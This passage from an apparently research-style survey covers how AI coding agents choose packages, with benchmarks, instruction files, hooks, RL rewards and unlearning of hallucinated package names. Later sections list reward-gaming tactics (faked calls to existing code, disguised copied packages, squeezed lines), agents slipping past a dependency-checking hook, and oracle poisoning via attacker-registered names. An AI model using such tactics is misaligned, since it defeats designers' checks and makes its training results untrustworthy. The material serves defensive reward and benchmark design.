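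Copying real maintainers' decisions doesn't solve the problem, because maintainers rarely record which alternatives they considered or why they rejected them. It would be better to have several experienced developers choose independently. The benchmark could then accept any answer that a good share of them defend, and report results on contested tasks separately. Singla and colleagues also plan to compare models with simple rules, such as always preferring what the project already has. If such a rule scores as well as the best model, the benchmark isn't testing much judgement.

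Package registries change, so a correct answer can become wrong after a benchmark is released. DepDec-Bench would judge each choice by the advisories available on a fixed date. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) hides every Python package released after a cutoff date, so that `pip` installs what it would have installed on that date.

Without such controls, tasks break over time. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a popular test of agents that work in a terminal. The audit found 28 defective tasks, 12 of which had broken since the benchmark's release. Repairing them hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents, but individual scores changed enough to affect comparisons between closely ranked agents.

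However, if a frozen registry's cutoff date is earlier than the end of a model's training data, the version numbers the model learned will be up to date, and the test can't detect an agent that relies on them. A test of version choice therefore needs recent releases, like those of 2 October 2026 that Sharma and colleagues used, but a test of reuse can use an old snapshot.

### Measuring the costs that come later

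Researchers can already measure some of the later work that a package creates. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) collects 203 real upgrades that broke the project using the package. In one, version 10 of `glob`, a package that finds files by pattern, replaced the call `glob.sync` with `globSync`, so the project's code had to change too. The agent gets the old project and an instruction to upgrade the package, and hidden tests check the result.

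Before accepting a task, Luo and colleagues confirmed that the original project worked, that the upgrade broke it, and that the developers' repair fixed it. They also confirmed that the repair failed without the upgrade, so an agent can't pass by changing the code and leaving the old version in place.

The best agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, succeeded in 100 of the 203 tasks, and all ten combinations of model and harness failed on the same 65. A common mistake was to update only some of the affected files. The benchmark contains only upgrades where somebody had to repair the code by hand, so the results don't measure how much work a typical upgrade takes. They do suggest that agents can't yet be trusted to keep packages up to date with almost no human work.

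Code that an agent writes itself can also make later changes harder. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) measures this effect by giving an agent the same task twice, once in the developers' version of a project and once in a version that already contains the agent's earlier changes. In one case the agent succeeded in the developers' version but failed in its own because it reused faulty logic it had written before. A benchmark that rewards reuse should therefore check that the reused function works.

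*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) compared how often later changes succeeded when they built on agents' code and on people's code, across four benchmarks and four models. Building on agents' code lowered the success rate more often. Standard measures of code quality explained little of the difference, and small unintended changes in behaviour were a clearer sign of it. Erosion and verbosity are therefore useful warnings, but a benchmark shouldn't use them in place of measuring how much work the next change takes.

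None of these tests compares a package with own code for the same job. One way to do so, which is only a proposal, would be to continue the date task:

1. Take the version that calls `dateutil` and the version with the home-made parser, both of which pass the tests.
2. Publish a fictional advisory saying that a certain malformed date makes `dateutil` hang, and release a repaired version in the test's private registry.
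3. Ask the same agent, in a new session, to do routine maintenance on each version. Then send the malformed date to both programs.
4. Change a requirement. Suppliers now also send the day of the year, so that 2 March becomes `2026-061`.
5. Record what each repair cost and whether anything else broke.

The advisory should appear where a tool such as `pip-audit` can find it, not in the prompt, because noticing the problem is part of the work. Only the project with `dateutil` would get a warning, even if the home-made parser had the same flaw. In step 4, `dateutil` already reads the new format, while the parser needs more code.

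SlopCodeBench already changes requirements midway, but the advisory and the direct comparison would be new. The result would depend heavily on which events the designers chose. A test with ten advisories and no new formats would favour writing the code, while one with ten new formats and no advisories would favour packages. It would be fairer to start from a project as it stood a year ago and replay the advisories, incompatible releases and feature requests that actually followed. These events should be more recent than the model's training data, which may otherwise include them.

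Even a faithful replay would miss rare disasters. If a package has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a malicious release reaching the project, a few hundred simulated years will probably include no such release. Testers would have to stage the attack, measure the damage, and multiply it by a separate estimate of the attack's probability.

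## How can agents be instructed or trained to choose well?

A developer can try to change an agent's choices with a context file, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which the harness gives the model at the start of each session. In the web shop, the developer might use the file to tell the agent to prefer existing libraries, or never to add a package without asking.

Lulla and Zhang designed a controlled experiment on whether such instructions work. They published the plan in June 2026, before collecting any data, so there are no results yet. Claude Code and Codex will each build parts of five programs, including a web server and a Unix-like shell, in both Python and JavaScript. Each program has five stages, and every stage needs something that a well-known package provides. The main test compares three conditions: no context file, a file with the instruction to "prefer reusing existing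 libraries over custom implementations", and a file with the opposite instruction. The researchers will also compare a preference with an outright ban, give the agent a tool for searching the package registry, and check whether it tells the user about every package it adds.

The plan is to run each stage once, so each agent will do only 50 runs per condition. With so few, a rise in package use from 50% to 60% could easily be chance. Lulla and Zhang will repeat one project five times to see how much the answers vary, and will run everything three times if the variation is too large. Every run also starts without installed packages, so the experiment can't show whether an instruction makes agents reuse a dependency the project already has. The experiment measures obedience more than judgement, since an agent that installed a package at every stage would follow the first instruction perfectly.

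*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow written instructions in real projects. It compared 621 versions of context files with 6,541 commits that agents made in 268 repositories. A model wrote a small program for each of 2,053 instructions to check whether a commit followed it. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. They followed many instructions every time and others never, partly because 540 instructions applied to only one commit, so their rate had to be 0% or 100%. The study did not include agents working without the files, and an agent told to write its tests with `pytest` might have done so anyway.

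Instructions seem to work better when they name a specific tool. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment by Gloaguen and others in which agents used tools far more often when a context file named them. The shop's developer should therefore probably write "use `lib/searchCache.js` for caching" instead of "reuse existing code", which leaves the agent to find the cache.

### Supplying documentation

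Some bad choices come from outdated information, which a harness can replace. Majdoub and colleagues built a system that lists the libraries a task needs, searches the web for their current documentation, and has a model write code from it. A validator checks the result and sends errors back for repair. On 300 tasks involving five fast-changing Python frameworks, including LangChain, the system reduced library errors from 168 to 104 for GPT-5 and from 302 to 137 for a Mistral model. The number of libraries GPT-5 invented fell from 28 to 11.

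The documentation was the most useful part of the system. DeepSeek-V3 made 196 errors when it received only the task, 114 with the full system, and 177 with everything except the documentation. But the system helps a model use a library correctly and doesn't help it decide whether it needs one. Its first step lists third-party libraries but leaves out Python's standard library. It also automatically installs any missing package after confirming that PyPI has it, a check that a slopsquatted package would pass.

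Retrieval doesn't reliably prevent invented names either. Sharma and colleagues cite a study by Djire and others in which retrieval reduced them in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and programming language.

Giving models specific version requirements helps more consistently. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026), a study of ten models, this lowered the measured rate of bad version choices by 20 to 36 percentage points. The paper concludes that prompting alone cannot solve the problem, because models follow the requirements they are given but don't come up with safe ones themselves. A harness that looks up safe versions and adds them to the prompt would get around much of this limitation.

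For code inside the repository, the test by Ma and colleagues suggests giving the agent a short list of functions instead of the full source. Their list covered only functions the agent had written, and the agent reused the library's functions less. An automatically generated list that also included the library's functions might avoid that, but a large repository has thousands of functions, so the harness would have to pick the relevant ones.

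### Instructions and checks

A harness can block an agent's edits even if the agent ignores its instructions. Sharma and colleagues demonstrated this kind of blocking with a hook called YUL. They asked Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without checking the registry. Claude Code obeyed and tried to edit the manifest, but YUL blocked the edit.

A hook can enforce only rules that a program can check, such as whether a package exists, has a published vulnerability or is on an approved list. It can't determine whether the shop needs a cache package. It could reject the first attempt and require the agent to list the existing dependencies it considered, but a model can easily write a convincing list without having checked any. Asking a person to approve the package might not help much either, because Claude Code users approve nearly all the prompts they see.

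Agents can also get around a hook without meaning to. DeepSeek once used Python code to assemble a list of dependencies, and YUL can't read such a list without running the code. More importantly, checking only new packages gives the agent a reason to write its own code, such as a thirty-line cache, even when a package would be better. A project with strict rules for packages should therefore also check new code for duplication and security flaws.

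### Where the preferences come from

The best-supported explanation for agents' preferences is that models repeat what was common in their training data. The evidence is strongest for version numbers, where agents write old versions from memory, and DeepSeek even treated newer ones as doubtful when a tool reported them.

The evidence on library choice is less direct. Older models overused NumPy and ignored Polars, as expected if they imitate popular code. Lulla and Zhang point out that Claude Code's recommendations changed when Anthropic introduced new models, not when it changed only the tool around them. This suggests that the preferences come from the model, but a model's later training can shape them as much as its original data. Churilov found that DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini together invented 1,005 package names, 344 of which both models produced. They may have learned from the same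 web pages, or they may form names in similar ways. To settle whether models prefer libraries because they are common in the training data, someone would have to train two models on data that differ only in how often each library appears.

Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. One common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each score with the group's average. If the score depends only on the tests, a passing solution that calls the colleague's cache scores the same as one that duplicates it, so training doesn't favour reuse. Ma and colleagues' results show that tests can miss duplication, but not that this kind of training caused it.

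Training environments may also push models towards writing their own code. They often run without internet access, for safety and so that results are repeatable. If `npm install` always fails there, attempts that rely on it score badly, while attempts with a hand-written cache pass. The model could then learn to avoid packages, even though nobody intended it. This is plausible but still conjecture. Codex once wrote its own code after failing to reach npm, but that happened during use, not training. Researchers could test the idea by training two copies of an open model on the same tasks, one with a local copy of the registry and one without, and then asking both to "add caching".

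### Training for parts of the choice

There seems to be no published work that trains a model to decide between reusing code, installing a package and writing its own. Several projects train related skills:

- **Finding code.** Sutawika, Soni and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScout*, use reinforcement learning to train agents to find the files, classes and functions relevant to a task, with only an ordinary terminal. An agent has to find the search cache before it can reuse it, but Ma and colleagues' agents often rewrote functions they had just read.
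- **Brevity.** *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes a model that fills in missing code using other files in the project. Its reward ranks the quality of each completion and includes a term for the number of lines, because extra lines could otherwise earn undeserved credit.
- **Security.** *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) first trains one model, based on Qwen3-8B, to recognize vulnerable code. That model's judgement then becomes part of the reward for a second model, which writes the code.

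### A possible reward

A reward for the whole decision could combine these goals with the scores that Singla and colleagues proposed for DepDec-Bench. The following version is only an illustration. A solution that fails any hidden test gets 0. Otherwise its reward is

r = 1 + 0.3U − 0.3N − 0.5V,

where U is 1 if the solution really uses suitable code or a suitable package that the project already has, N is 1 if it adds a package it doesn't need, and V is 1 if it chooses a version with a published vulnerability. Each is otherwise 0. A passing solution gets at least 0.2, so the model never does better by failing on purpose.

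Suppose the model makes four attempts at caching the shop's exchange rates. The last two columns show how far each attempt's score is above or below the group's average, first with this reward and then with a reward of 1 for passing the tests.

| Attempt | U | N | V | Reward | Against the average | With tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the colleague's search cache | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | +0.675 | +0.25 |
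| Writes a new cache | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.375 | +0.25 |
| Installs an old, vulnerable cache package | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.425 | +0.25 |
| Fails the tests | – | – | – | 0 | −0.625 | −0.75 |

If tests alone determined the reward, training would encourage the first three attempts equally. The new reward discourages using the vulnerable package and encourages reusing the old cache most. It still encourages writing a new cache, because that scores above the group's average. Once the model stops making the two worst mistakes, a typical group might contain two attempts that reuse the old cache and two that write a new one. The average would then be 1.15, and writing a new cache would score 0.15 below it, so training would discourage it.

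The weights are judgement calls. If the bonus for reuse were much larger, a model might use the search cache for jobs it doesn't suit, as long as the tests still passed.

The formula also favours bespoke code in one respect, because V counts known flaws in packages but not unknown flaws in new code. A model that detects vulnerable code, like the one in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, could supply a matching penalty for new code. But the detector would make mistakes, which the model being trained could learn to exploit.

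### How a model could game the reward

A model in training will find ways to score well without doing what the designers wanted. For example, it could earn the reuse bonus by importing the search cache, calling it once, discarding the result and doing the work with its own code. Neither an import check nor a log showing that the function ran would catch this.

A better check is to make the search cache return a wrong rate and rerun the tests. If they still pass, the solution didn't depend on the cache. Making the cache return nothing wouldn't work, because the shop would treat it as an ordinary empty cache, fetch the rate again and pass even if it relied on the cache.

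The same check works for new packages. If the tests pass without a package that the model imported, the package was unnecessary. If the solution does use the package, someone has to judge whether existing code would have been enough, so the designers should decide that for each task in advance.

A model could also avoid the penalty for new packages by copying a package's code and disguising it. It might paste the source of `lru-cache` into `lib/store.js`, rename the variables and leave the manifest unchanged. N and V would then both be 0, even if the copied version had a published vulnerability. A plagiarism detector could compare new files with the source of popular packages and count close matches as dependencies. It would catch copies with renamed variables but probably not thorough rewrites.

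A penalty for length would help too, since a general-purpose cache is much longer than the shop needs. A model could avoid the penalty by squeezing several statements onto one line, so it should count tokens instead of lines. The model could also leave out error handling, which hidden tests for errors would discourage. The penalty should start only well above the length of a good solution. Copying is sometimes acceptable, so the reward could accept a short copy that names its source and keeps the licence notice.

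Finally, a model could choose an obscure package that has no advisories because nobody has examined it. A list of approved packages prevents that. The scoring program should also inspect what the agent installed, since the manifest may not list everything.

### Training on pairs of tasks

If most training tasks come from projects that already have everything they need, a model can do well without installing packages and may make a habit of never installing them, even if nobody can game the reward. Singla and colleagues plan to test agents on pairs of projects that differ only in whether a dependency is present. The same pairs would also be useful for training.

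Suppose the request is to shrink uploaded product photos. One project already has an image library, while the other has none, and home-made code is too slow to pass the tests. The right answer is to use the library in the first project and to install one in the second. The reward above would give:

| Strategy | Library present | Library absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always install another library | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
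| Never install anything | 1.3 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Check the project first | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.15 |

Checking first earns an average of 0.5 more reward than never installing. If the library were present in 90% of the tasks, checking would average 1.27 and never installing 1.17. With a difference of only 0.1, training would favor checking much less strongly.

Other pairs should include one project where bespoke code is the right choice and one where a package is. For example, one shop could run on a single server and the other on five servers that must always show the same price. A bespoke local cache is enough for the first, but the second needs a shared cache such as Redis and a package to connect to it.

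The two projects must not contain accidental clues to the answer. If the designers delete a library but leave an unused import behind, the model may learn to look for such leftovers. The designers should therefore test the model on projects and libraries that weren't used in training.

### Unlearning invented names

Training has already reduced one dependency mistake, the invention of package names. *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) presents adaptive unlearning, which changes the model so that it produces fewer unknown names, whereas PackMonitor blocks such names as a model writes them.

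1. The model answers programming questions that tend to make it invent packages, and then lists the packages its code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely. It also holds all the other text close to what the model wrote before. Without this last part, the model's coding ability fell severely.
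4. When a question stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

To make invented names less likely, the method uses a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. Let x be the probability the model now gives an invented name, divided by the probability the original model gave it. The loss can be written as

ln(1 + x^β),

where β controls the strength. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 at the start, when x = 1. It falls to 0.10 when the name has become ten times less likely and to 0.01 when it has become a hundred times less likely. After that, there is almost nothing left to gain, so training stops pushing. Simpler methods keep pushing and can damage the rest of the model.

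In tests of two DeepSeek-Coder models on Python questions, the smaller model's share of invented packages fell from 21.2% to 2.6%, and its average score on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. The larger model's share fell from 27.8% to 6.1%, but its coding score also fell, from 77.4% to 73.2%.

The evidence that this carries over to new tasks is weak. Spracklen and colleagues trained on 20 questions and tested on 40 new versions of those same questions. The effect on the smaller model was also less limited to package names than they suggest. Its ordinary code barely changed, but its responses to general instructions changed about 70% as much as its package recommendations. Nobody has published a test of the method on a current frontier model.

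The method can teach a model to recommend packages that exist, but not to decide whether a package is needed. In one example, the model was asked for a Python web framework and first recommended the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi`. After training, it recommended `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. The program accepted both because their names are on PyPI, but `wsgiref` is part of Python's standard library and needs no installation.

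### When an attacker registers the name

The method treats a package name as real if it is in the registry, but an attacker can add packages to the registry. Suppose a model often invents `fast-rates`, and an attacker publishes malware under that name before training begins. The program finds the name in the registry and labels it real, so training makes the model recommend the malware more often, and nothing in the process reveals the mistake. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and advise using a saved list that somebody has checked for such packages.

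The opportunity has been rare so far, since only about 1% of the invented package names in Churilov's study were registered within six months. But an attacker who registered 23 of the names that all five models invented would change about 9% of the "invented" labels to "real".

Package creation dates offer a partial defence. A model can't have learned about a package created after its training data ended, so if it suggests that package's name, it invented the name, no matter who has since registered it. Churilov applied a similar rule by comparing each package's creation date with the time the model produced the name. In unlearning, the program could label every package newer than the model's training data as invented, or leave it out of the training.

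This rule doesn't catch malicious packages that are older than the training data. It would also discourage the model from suggesting good new packages, which an agent would then have to find by searching the registry.
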